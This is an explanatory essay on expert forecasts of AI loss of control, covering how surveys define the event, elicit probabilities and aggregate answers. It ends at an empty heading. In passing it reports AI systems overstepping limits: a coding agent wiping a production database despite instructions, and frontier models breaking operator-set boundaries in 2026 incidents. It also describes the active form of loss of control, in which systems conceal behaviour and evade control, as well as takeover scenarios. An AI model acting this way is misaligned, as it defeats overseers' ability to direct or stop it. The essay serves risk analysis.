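# Expert forecasts of AI loss of control and how to plan under uncertain timelines

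## What loss of control means and what a forecast of it states

Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Nothing on that scale has happened, so researchers cannot estimate its probability from past cases. They ask experts instead, and the answers range from well under one percent to well over half. The answers differ partly because experts disagree about where the technology is heading and partly because they are answering different questions.

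Two surveys from the middle of 2026 produced very different probabilities, but they asked about different events over different periods. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 people, most of them current or former US officials, whose median (middle) answer was a 33 percent chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow. That survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and people could lose control of AI without anything like that following, so the figures don't show that the officials were thirty times as worried as the experts.

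### What counts as losing control

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes loss of control as a situation in which advanced AI systems are running beyond human control and there is "no clear path to regaining control". The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), gave AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across domains, as its example of such a system, but the 2026 edition dropped the example. The deletion is only weak evidence of a change in thinking, but the current definition does not require a system to match people at everything.

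The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a slightly different test, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The two tests give different results in unusual cases. Suppose everyone knows that switching off certain data centres would restore control, but hospitals and payment systems now depend on them and nobody can bear the consequences of a shutdown. The Singapore wording arguably does not apply, because there is a clear path to regaining control, but the Safety Report's wording does. For most purposes a forecaster could treat the two tests as the same.

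Loss of control covers many more incidents if the definition leaves out how hard it is to regain control. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, loss of control occurs when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, mention a coding system that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This incident counts under the Code but not under the Safety Report's wording, because people regained control without much trouble.

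An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said that "loss of control" covers a "very wide spectrum" and that a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails technically qualifies. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a still wider definition, under which individuals and groups can lose degrees of control to AI far below superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans across domains), and have been able to for a long time. On a definition that wide, the probability of loss of control is close to one, so there is little left to forecast. Broad definitions still suit a regulator who wants companies to report trouble early, but a forecaster needs a definition narrow enough that the event might not happen.

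### The active and the passive form

Loss of control can be active, where a system undermines oversight in pursuit of its own goals, or passive, where people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the passive form as growing out of competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions. For example, a bank might let an AI system approve loans because its rivals do. If the system performs well and the staff who could have checked its work move on, after some years nobody at the bank could take the job back. This could happen even if the system had no goals of its own. One respondent to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI" and about the human skills that had weakened in the meantime.

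According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, active loss of control requires three things at once. A system must be able to undermine control, which includes concealing its behaviour, planning and acting on its own in complex environments, and evading attempts to rein it in. It must have a propensity to use that capability, either because its goals conflict with what its developers intended or because somebody directed it to. And people must have deployed it somewhere with enough access to do harm. Anyone who thinks one of these is very unlikely has to give active loss of control a low probability, even if they are sure of the other two. They can still think passive loss of control is likely, because it doesn't require a hostile propensity.

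So it matters which form a question covers, and the standard texts differ on this. The Safety Report's chapter on loss of control covers the active form and leaves the passive form largely to a discussion of human autonomy. The Singapore definition covers both. According to the findings of the survey of security practitioners, the question was about AI operating "outside human control", which could include both forms. In the same survey, 39 percent ranked humans gradually ceding agency to AI among the top three threats to national security. Some of them probably had the passive form in mind when they gave their probability, though it is unclear how many.

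Passive loss also has no obvious date. *Signals in the Noise* recounts that older safety literature mostly treated loss of control as a threshold event, with a system either under human control or not. When control is lost gradually through drift and dependency, there is no such threshold, so two people could agree on everything that will happen in the next decade and still disagree on whether humans had lost control by the end of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes gradual emergence as more likely and grades the problem by levels, up to a Level 5 at which corrective measures no longer work.

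### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse with it

A contained incident falls short of loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several that came to light in July and August 2026, in which frontier models broke through the boundaries their operators had set and acted against real systems. These were serious enough that members of Congress asked for a briefing. But the organisations involved could still investigate and publish what they found, which suggests that control was not extremely costly or impossible to regain. Such incidents may still be evidence that loss of control is becoming more likely.

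The border is blurry, though. Stix and colleagues sort events into "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government risk assessment, and warn that none of their boundaries is exact. A bounded event would meet the Safety Report's definition if containing it cost enough.

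Mass death is distinct from loss of control, because it can happen while humans remain in full control of their AI, if some of them use it to build a weapon. Forecasters also define "catastrophe" very differently. In the study that the University of Queensland (2026) announced in June, more than a million deaths counted as a catastrophe, but so did financial losses above $100 billion, even without deaths, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about more than 10 million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the deaths of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, which today means over 800 million.

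Permanent disempowerment means that humanity survives but never again decides its own future. It is close to the case in the Safety Report's definition where regaining control is impossible, applied to all of humanity. Loss of control can be narrower, since the definition requires only one system, and it can also end, though with terrible losses. Even where nobody can ever regain control, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says the result will not always be extinction or catastrophe. It lists outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

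Extinction is the narrowest of the four. An AI takeover, in which systems seize power against human wishes, would not necessarily cause it. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that large fractions of humanity would die after a takeover by misaligned AI but that literal extinction is unlikely. Stix and colleagues use "strict" loss of control for events such as human extinction, so a low probability for it is compatible with a high probability of loss of control in the ordinary sense.

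### Why one person can give each a different number

Probability theory puts few limits on how these numbers relate. If one event is a special case of another, it cannot be more probable. Everyone dying is a special case of more than 10 million people dying, so a person who gives AI-caused extinction a 5 percent chance and AI-caused deaths of more than 10 million people a 2 percent chance over the same period has made a mistake. Loss of control and mass death overlap, but neither is a special case of the other, so either may be more probable.

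*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lays out estimates published by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He gave AI takeover a probability of 22 percent. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 20 percent, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in some way at 46 percent, which combines the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths without takeover, and 15 for other routes, such as a permanent dystopia. Christiano could therefore have accurately given "the risk from AI" as 11, 20, 22 or 46 percent, depending on which outcome was meant.

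These estimates also give a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. Dividing the 11 percent for deaths from takeover by the 22 percent for takeover gives about a 50 percent chance that most humans die if AI takes over. Strictly, this is a minimum, because the 22 percent includes takeovers that happen after the ten-year window for deaths. A reader who thinks 50 percent is far too high or far too low disagrees with Christiano in a way that would be hard to see from the headline numbers alone.

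The security practitioners' answers are also consistent with one another if they expect most losses of control to be reversible, survivable, or slow and passive. Most of those who estimated the probability of AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050 gave a figure far below the median for loss of control, and a majority put extinction lower still.

### What a complete forecast contains

A forecast that anyone can check or compare has four parts: the event, the horizon by which it must occur, the condition on which the number depends, and the forecaster who gave it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 1 percent figure is the median expert panelist's estimate of the chance, if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, that by 2050 there will be an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Readers might not notice if the condition about slow progress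 were left out, but the same experts gave 5 percent for rapid progress, so anyone who expects AI to match the best humans by 2030 would be using a number five times too low.

An overall forecast is the average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each condition is. For example, if progress could only be slow or rapid, two forecasters might agree that the risk is 1 percent under slow progress and 5 percent under rapid progress. If the first gives rapid progress a 25 percent chance, their overall forecast is 2 percent (a quarter of 5 percent plus three quarters of 1 percent). If the second is certain of rapid progress, their overall forecast is 5 percent.

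Headlines often omit the conditions attached to a forecast. The University of Queensland's warning that 18 of 24 AI risks are each more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes applies only if nobody acts to reduce risk over the next five years. Without that condition, the warning reads as an unconditional prediction. Even more often, people don't specify the event being forecast. People in the field share estimates of "p(doom)", but as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out, some of them mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

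A group forecast summarizes many people's answers in a few numbers. One extreme answer can change the mean (the average) a lot but barely affects the median (the middle answer). If five people say 1, 1, 2, 10 and 80 percent, the median is 2 percent and the mean is almost 19 percent. The interquartile range spans the middle half of the answers. For the security practitioners' question about control, it ran from 15 to 75 percent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that answers clustered towards both ends, so relatively few people may hold the view that the median suggests.

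An interquartile range like this measures how much people differ from each other. Measuring each person's uncertainty requires a separate question. For the arrival of AGI, the same survey asked everyone for the dates by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that it would have arrived. Someone who answers 2028, 2032 and 2050 has a best guess of 2032 but is quite unsure, mostly about how much later it could be.

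### Who gets called an expert

Headlines about what "experts" believe draw on at least four kinds of people. One group is published machine-learning researchers; Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues that reached 2,778 of them. These researchers know how the systems work but may not have thought about how a society might lose control of them. AI safety researchers, such as Christiano, have focused on that question. Many presumably chose the work because the risk already worried them, so a high average risk estimate from this group partly reflects who joins it.

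Security officials know how governments respond to threats and how those responses fail. Of the 111 people in the practitioners' survey, 87 percent serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. The survey team recruited respondents through professional networks and personal recommendations, and acknowledges that this probably brought in more people who see AI as an important policy issue than random sampling would have.

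Superforecasters earn the title through accurate past forecasts and need no background in AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the company Good Judgment Inc. recruits some of them from the most accurate forecasters on its public forecasting site, though most qualified through an earlier research tournament. Their accuracy held up over several years of questions, nearly all about geopolitics.

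## How surveys turn opinions into probabilities

Most experts don't already have a probability of losing control of AI in mind, so a survey team has to draw one out of them, which researchers call elicitation. The resulting number depends partly on whom the team invites, how it words the event, what form of answer it accepts, what it rewards, whether it asks for reasons, and how it combines the answers.

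The best-documented case is a survey by the research group AI Impacts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about AI's future in October 2023, and they published the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* two years later. The answers are now dated, since the survey took place less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts ran it again in 2024, but Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the method, still described those results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and AI Impacts listed none on its blog the following January. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that is an opinion about policy and doesn't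 update the 2023 probabilities.

### Choosing and inviting respondents

AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could contact who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, and about 15 percent took part. With a response rate like that, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. If half of a field is worried about AI, and worried people are twice as likely to reply, two thirds of the respondents will be worried.

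To limit this, AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part, sent many reminders and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risks. Grace's best evidence that activists didn't dominate the survey comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or something similarly bad was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. Only about a tenth of all respondents said the subject particularly interested them.

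That check seems convincing against one kind of bias, but it does less to rule out bias from researchers who decline because they dislike this sort of question. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined. Grace thinks such people are few, though the evidence is thin. In 2024, twelve non-respondents explained why they hadn't taken part, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from such research. Known differences in response rates bias the results in more than one direction. Women took part at about two thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or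 disempowerment.

Who is invited also matters. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London (UCL), surveyed a broader group. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI-related preprints, including social scientists who study AI, and offered no payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of those invited, which is the rate to compare with AI Impacts' 14 or 15 percent.

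A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of an event at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent range. People who attend an event about existential risk are presumably more worried than most, but the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, replaced free answers with ranges, and asked more than two years later, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

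### Wording the event

AI Impacts split its respondents at random and gave each group a slightly different question about the worst outcomes. All three versions asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the period. The 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues gives the results:

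| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The event in the second row is a special case of the event in the first, because if humans fail to control advanced AI and die out as a result, then AI advances have caused their extinction. The second event therefore can't be more probable, yet its median was twice as high. No respondent saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error and the much smaller 2022 survey produced the same medians of 5 and 10 percent. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine.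 Adding a few words about the cause moved the median by as much as many real disagreements between experts would.

The 10 percent is the probability respondents gave that an inability to control AI leads to extinction or something comparable, but it is easy to misquote as the chance of losing control of AI. Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of that probability respondents meant for literal extinction and how much for disempowerment.

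Wording had a far larger effect on dates. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The questions about occupations came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and thinking through real jobs may have made full automation seem further off. AI Impacts had tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered, so careful preparation doesn't always prevent this sort of problem.

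Critics quoted by Scientific American object to the survey's framing. Dietterich says some questions require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. That is true of one question, in which AI Impacts asked how good or bad the long-run effects of such machines would be. But the three questions in the table don't require that assumption, and their medians are no lower than the 5 percent that respondents gave to "extremely bad" effects when they did have to assume it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who regretted taking part, objects that the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. This is a fair complaint about most of the questions, although the one version that did name a mechanism, if only loosely, got higher answers.

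The magazine also points to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good possible and treats AI as a potential threat to human survival. Grace replies in the FAQ that money for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of it is used to pay respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. This answers the suspicion that somebody bent the results, but not quite the worry that funders' interests affect which questions get asked.

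Dietterich's other objection is that most respondents aren't doing a careful risk analysis. Grace mostly agrees. AI Impacts told respondents to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* to expect it to take about 15 minutes and to give their "current best guesses". Grace defends the guesses on narrower grounds, saying that people used to claim nobody working in AI worried about extinction and the survey showed this was false. A median of 5 percent from quick guesses is good evidence that some people working in AI do worry about extinction, but rather poor evidence that the risk is 5 percent.

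### Asking without a prompt

O'Donovan's UCL team avoided the framing problem by letting researchers name their own concerns. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories. Malicious use came first at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk was at 3.4 percent. Writing for the team, Karanam answers the question in the title of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

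An open question about people's greatest worry measures what comes first to mind or what they rank highest, so the share who name existential risk doesn't show how likely respondents think it is. Suppose all 3,718 researchers think there is a 5 percent chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity, and are also sure that AI is spreading misinformation today. They might all name misinformation as their greatest worry. The share naming existential risk would then be zero, even though the median probability of extinction would still be 5 percent.

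In an AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For the spread of false information, 86 percent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme", more than for any other scenario. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were not set right ranked seventh by extreme concern. Even among respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

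The 3.4 percent also leaves out some worries that belong with loss of control. Karanam's full list has separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent). Together with existential risk, they add up to 10.4 percent, although the true share of researchers is probably somewhat lower because the team could put one answer into as many as three categories. This would make these worries together about as common as malicious use. The UCL results still show what researchers would like governments to work on first, which the AI Impacts probabilities don't measure.

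### Choosing the response scale

Experts' forecasts for the same event can depend on whether they are asked for a year or a probability. For every question about dates, AI Impacts gave half of its respondents a set of probabilities and asked for the years ("when will there be a 50 percent chance?"). It gave the other half a set of years and asked for the probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). The two forms should produce the same forecast, but for machines that outperform humans at every task, the first group reached a 50 percent chance after 17 years and the second after 34. AI Impacts doesn't know which form is more accurate, so its published date of 2047 gives them equal weight.

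The largest recorded effect of survey design involves small probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a long-range forecasting contest. Williams, writing with the institute, describes the sample as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. Respondents asked for a percentage gave a median probability of human extinction by 2100 of 5 percent. Others were shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the gap was also nearly six orders of magnitude.

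Neither number was probably a settled opinion. People tend to enter whole numbers in a percentage box, and 5 is a natural choice for "unlikely but possible". Hearing about lightning suggests to them that the right answer is closer to the probability of a freak accident. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Grace argues that experts mostly don't have the same problem. A researcher who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, and it's hard to see why they would type 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or more, and it would be strange if those were all confused attempts to express a tiny probability. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher answers than the rest, whereas one would expect lower answers if familiarity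 with rare events made people's estimates more realistic. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, similarly guessed that the experts in the tournament mostly had views already and that the superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities.

These arguments make it unlikely that the researchers' 5 percent stands for one in millions, but they don't rule out that it stands for 1 or 2 percent. To test this directly, a survey could randomly assign AI researchers to either format, with or without the examples. The same employee noted that forecasting low probabilities is "very little studied".

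### Rewarding accuracy

AI Impacts paid people to take part, which raises the response rate but doesn't reward anyone for thinking harder. Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy with a scoring rule. A common one, the Brier score, penalises a forecaster by the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* should expect a penalty of

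*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

The expected penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. The incentive is weak for rare events, though. A forecaster who believes a risk is 5 percent expects a penalty of 0.0475 for reporting 5 percent and 0.0491 for reporting 1 percent.

The rule fails for extinction because nobody would be left to pay or collect the money. The forecaster faces the penalty only if extinction does not happen, and the penalty is then *p*², so the best answer is zero whatever the forecaster believes. The rule works almost as badly for permanent disempowerment, since winnings might be worth little to people who no longer run their own affairs. A forecast for 2100 would also pay off too late to motivate most adults. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concluded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting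 tournaments in their usual form suit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

One response is to score people on nearer events that bear on the risk. In the spring of 2026, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what length of software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measuring length by how long the task takes a human expert. The answer will be known within months. But someone could predict this well and still be badly wrong about whether people will keep control of the systems.

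Reciprocal scoring is meant to reward answers to the distant question itself. The organisers put the same question to two groups and pay each forecaster for predicting the other group's median. That median is available as soon as the survey closes, so nobody has to wait until 2100. If forecasters expect the other group to be well informed and trying hard, their best strategy is to work out the most defensible probability and assume the others will arrive at it too.

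Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for agreeing with the other group, even when that group is wrong. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to put the risk at 20 percent but expects the other group to say 3. Answering 3 gives the better expected score, but then those reasons don't affect the result. If both groups share a mistake, both will score well for repeating it. The method can get people to take an unanswerable question seriously, but it can't show whether their forecasts are right.

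Some survey questions produce numbers that are easy to mistake for probabilities. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for the progress AI had made. The average answer for "rapid" was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Readers on a public forum objected that a predicted vote share is different from a probability, since a candidate expected to win 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning.

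Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 26 percent (a fifth of 90 plus four fifths of 10). A panelist scored by squared error should answer 26, while one scored by absolute error should answer 10, the more likely of the two outcomes. Neither answer is the panelist's own probability of 20 percent, which is what most readers want to know. Many panelists probably did none of this arithmetic. At least one, a superforecaster, later said he had read the question as asking for his own probability.

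By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now describes the 23 percent as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It also accepted another complaint, that "rapid" only had to be the best match of three options and might not describe 2030 very well. Its researchers defended the design by saying that people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress has been, whereas anyone can count votes. That is a reasonable defence of asking about the vote, but panelists could have given their own probability first and then predicted the vote. The 23 percent may well be close to what the experts believed, but there is no way to check.

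### Collecting reasons

Misreadings like that one are easier to catch when people explain their answers. A panelist who writes "I doubt progress will be this fast" next to a predicted vote share has probably answered the wrong question. Explanations also show whether two people who both say 5 percent have the same reasons. One may think dangerous AI is centuries away, while the other may expect it in ten years but trust engineers to contain it. New evidence about the pace of progress should change the first person's estimate far more than the second's.

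AI Impacts asked only some of its respondents for written explanations, and Dietterich criticizes the survey for not requiring reasons. By contrast, the institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* draws on 1.7 million words of explanation from three rounds of questions. Explanations take time to write, and busy people are more likely to refuse a long survey, so requiring them may leave a smaller and keener group of respondents. Respondents may also pick a number first and find reasons for it afterward.

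Some organisers then show forecasters one another's reasons, hoping the better arguments will persuade them. The results so far are modest. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were concerned about AI and people who were sceptical. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by about 20 percentage points, and neither side moved much towards the other.

### Combining the answers

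Suppose five experts give the probability of some catastrophe as 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 70 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 19.2 percent. A third method is the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back to a probability. In this example, the result is about 4.8 percent.

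The methods respond very differently to a change in a single answer:

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 70 percent | 5% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| The lowest falls to one in a million | 5% | 19.2% | 1.2% |
| The highest rises to 99 percent | 5% | 25.0% | 9.6% |

The median doesn't show how worried the two most worried experts are. One of them supplies 14 of the mean's 19.2 points, which the mean alone doesn't show. The mean is still the probability to use if exactly one of the five experts is right and we can't tell which. The geometric mean of odds treats the step from 0.1 to 1 percent as about as large as the step from 1 to 10 percent, which makes sense if experts differ by factors rather than by percentage points. But the result doesn't show how much it depends on very small answers, which the "1 in X" experiment gives most reason to distrust.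 A single answer of zero makes the result zero, so analysts have to replace zeros with some small number, and their choice can determine the result.

The same thing happens with real answers. For the first question in the AI Impacts table, a journalist could accurately write that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5 percent, that the average is 16 percent, or that 47 percent of researchers put it at 10 percent or more. The last is perhaps the most informative, because it gives some idea of how many researchers share the concern.

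To estimate dates, AI Impacts collects three pairs of years and probabilities from each person, fits a smooth curve through them and averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. Three points give little information about the far end of a curve, and a respondent's latest point was often for 50 years ahead, so a combined date such as 2116 depends partly on the type of curve the analysts chose.

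More elaborate methods are meant to correct the average. Experts read many of the same papers, so a simple average counts their shared information several times and gives too little weight to what each of them knows separately. In *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, Peker and Wilkening ask forecasters to predict the others' average, use the answers to estimate the shared starting point, and move the combined forecast away from it. This improved calibration in experimental prediction tasks, so events given a 20 percent chance happened closer to 20 percent of the time. The method is appealing for unprecedented events because it needs no record of past forecasts, but we can only guess whether it would help there.

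A single combined number cannot show how unsure the individual experts are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes roughly half of the spread in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to the uncertainty each expert expressed.

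## What the 2026 surveys found

Four surveys published in 2026 collected estimates of the risk of losing control of AI, or of disasters that might follow from it. Only one included a question about loss of control itself. The others covered mass death, severe harm of several kinds, and extinction or permanent disempowerment. None of the four groups surveyed was a random sample of AI researchers. The newest estimates for AI researchers in general are still AI Impacts' 2023 medians of 5 and 10 percent.

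### The chance of losing control within ten years

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put the direct question to US national security practitioners in a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology. They invited 350 people and received 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The survey had more than 70 questions, took 30 to 50 minutes and paid $150, and 16 people answered it in an interview. The response rate of about a third is good, but the invitations went out through professional networks, not to a random sample. The project's funder and partner, the Future of Life Institute, has campaigned against building superintelligence before scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

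The practitioners gave a median probability of 33 percent that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, and 87 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. Most respondents therefore think the risk is substantial, but they disagree widely about whether loss of control is likely.

The median respondent expected AGI-like systems in 2032, and 80 percent of respondents expected them by 2035. The survey described these systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty people said it would never happen. The ten-year period ends in 2036, so for a typical respondent, much of the 33 percent probably comes from systems that don't far surpass humans.

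The same people gave much lower probabilities for mass death. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most gave a lower probability, typically between 1 and 5 percent. For extinction within 50 years, a majority answered below 1 percent. Both periods are much longer than the ten years used for loss of control, which ought to push the numbers up. Someone who gives 33 percent for loss of control by 2036 and 3 percent for 10 million deaths by 2050 must think there is at least a 10 in 11 chance that a loss of control by 2036 would not kill that many people by 2050.

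The institute has sometimes described its results more strongly than the data allow. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the institute's blog, Mauro (2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch that respondents are "very confident" AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median respondent put the chance at one in three. Perhaps Tkeshelashvili meant that respondents are confident there is a real risk, which would fit the 87 percent. But a journalist who relied on the quotation would report that respondents think loss of control is nearly certain.

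The survey team asked respondents how likely the 10-million-death catastrophe was, and how much risk of it society should accept at most in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions. Of those, 61 percent, or about 34 people, put the risk at or above the level they found acceptable. The foreword to the survey report calls them a majority of respondents, but they are less than a third of the sample.

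Respondents also chose from ranges instead of giving exact figures. Of the 56, fewer than half (45 percent) put the risk in a higher range than the limit they would accept. Another 16 percent put both in the same range, so their answers don't show which is larger. Respondents agreed little on the limit. Among everyone who answered that question, 35 percent would accept less than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, 12 percent would accept 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to say.

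### Whether anyone could notice and respond

Practitioners' views on how institutions would respond probably deserve more weight than their views on how AI will develop, since many of them have spent years inside those institutions. Their views in the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues were not encouraging, and one respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent of respondents chose speed of response, 48 percent chose legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38 percent chose coordination between government and companies.

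Respondents were split on whether reliable warning signs would appear before an AGI-like system arrives. Thirty-nine percent were confident that they would and 39 percent were sceptical, while only 5 percent were very confident. The question covered only the arrival of AGI, so a respondent could expect plenty of warning of that and still expect loss of control to go unnoticed. In written answers, several respondents worried about what would happen after a warning, because they knew of no threshold or process that would lead from a warning sign to a decision.

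The survey team also asked whether operators could detect the problem, intervene and restore safe behaviour if an agentic system (one that carries out long tasks on its own) exceeded its limits. Forty-eight percent said this "depends entirely on implementation", and 26 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible. The question is close to the definition of loss of control, which depends on whether people have a way to regain it. The most common answer is mildly hopeful because it implies that good engineering could preserve a way to regain control. It also implies that nobody should assume a system has one without examining it.

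Governments may be able to act faster than these answers suggest. In a separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which closed on 10 June, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order wouldn't have counted towards the forecast, because the company had already released the models, but it showed that a government could intervene at short notice.

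The practitioners all answered before the containment failures that became public in the summer. According to Mauro, the survey closed just before the first. The incidents could have raised the median by showing that frontier models do break through the boundaries their operators set. They could also have lowered some people's estimates, since the operators regained control. Without a follow-up survey, we can only guess which effect would have been larger.

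### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

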